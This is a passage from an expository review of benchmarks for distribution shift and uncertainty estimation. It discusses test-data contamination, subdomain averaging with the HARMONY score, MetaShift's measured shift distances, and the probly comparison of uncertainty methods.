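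Experiments like these cannot detect memorised answers. Hidden test data, such as the Lausanne scans, remain the surest protection against them. Koh and colleagues instead keep a separate leaderboard for entries that use external data. This keeps comparisons between training methods fair if entrants disclose what they used, but it doesn't show whether the external data included test images.

### Averages that hide subdomains

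The pooled Shifts scores depend on the proportions of in-domain and shifted data. If only a tenth of a service's requests were shifted, the weather ensemble's precipitation accuracy would be about 66% instead of 57.3%. WILDS avoids this dependence on some datasets by scoring the worst group, much as worst-subgroup coverage does for prediction intervals.

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a measure of how well an average represents a benchmark's subdomains. They form the subdomains by grouping questions for which a language model gives similar predictions. A subdomain with share $w_i$ of the questions and accuracy $a_i$ gets the weight

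$$p_i \propto w_i \exp\!\left(-\left(\frac{a_i - \bar a}{b}\right)^2\right),$$

where $\bar a$ is the overall accuracy and $b$ grows with the typical spread of the accuracies. Their score, HARMONY, is the entropy of these weights divided by its maximum, so it runs from 0 to 1.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues computed HARMONY for 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 models, then removed overly similar questions to rebalance the benchmarks. Average accuracy changed substantially on benchmarks with low HARMONY, such as the medical test PubMedQA, but stayed fairly stable on BoolQ. A benchmark's reported average can therefore depend on how many questions of each kind it includes.

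HARMONY would be a poor indicator of distribution shift because it does not measure the size of the accuracy gaps between subdomains. Suppose accuracy is 90% in one subdomain and 50% in another. If the first supplies 90% of the questions, HARMONY is about 0.17. If each supplies half, both accuracies are equally far from the average and HARMONY is exactly 1, even though the gap is still 40 points. The in-domain and shifted parts of the weather evaluation data are nearly equal in size, so treating them as the subdomains would also give a value close to 1. Reporting the in-domain and shifted scores separately is simpler and more informative.

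### Measured distances and a shared protocol

Liang and Zou (2022) built *MetaShift* to test more than one shift. They used the object labels in an existing image collection to form 12,868 sets of images, such as cats with a sink or dogs on a shelf, across 410 classes. Within each class, they linked two sets if many images belonged to both, then used the whole network of links to give each set a position. The distance between two sets' positions measures the shift between them.

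In one test, a network had to distinguish cats from dogs, and every test image showed a dog on a shelf. The training cats stayed the same while the training dogs came from increasingly distant sets. With ordinary training, accuracy fell from 84% at a distance of 0.44 to 24% at 1.43.

On all four such tasks, ordinary training was the best of five methods at the smallest distance. At the largest, IRM was best on two tasks, and Group DRO and another method, CDANN, on one each. A benchmark that tested only one distance would not have shown this reversal. But distance doesn't measure how much a shift reduces accuracy. At a distance of about 1.4, ordinary training still reached 73% accuracy on elephants and horses, three times its accuracy on the dogs. The approach also needs detailed tags, which a log of raw sensor readings may lack, and Liang and Zou's comparison covers only accuracy.

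The *probly* package addresses the lack of a common protocol. Hofman and colleagues use it to run many uncertainty methods on the same tests, so that differences in code and metrics do not obscure the comparison. They found that the ranking of methods can change considerably from one dataset to another. Because their main comparisons use ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and general-purpose tabular datasets, the rankings may not hold on industrial data under distribution shift.

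Hofman and colleagues also use datasets with several human labels per record, which lets them check conformal prediction record by record. On one dataset, a method with a 90% target averaged 90% coverage, but its prediction sets contained at least 90% of the label probability for only 74% of the records. The French brain scans in Shifts would suit a similar check because seven experts outlined the lesions, but the benchmark supplies only their consensus.

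The Shifts scores also do not measure whether uncertainty estimates lead to better decisions. Malinin and colleagues say it is unclear how a route planner would use an uncertain power estimate, or how to show a doctor uncertain voxels without distracting them. The *probly* comparison includes one test of this kind, active learning, in which the uncertainty scores determine which records people label next. On two tabular datasets, no method beat choosing the records for which a plain network's two most likely classes were closest in probability, and most did not beat choosing records at random.
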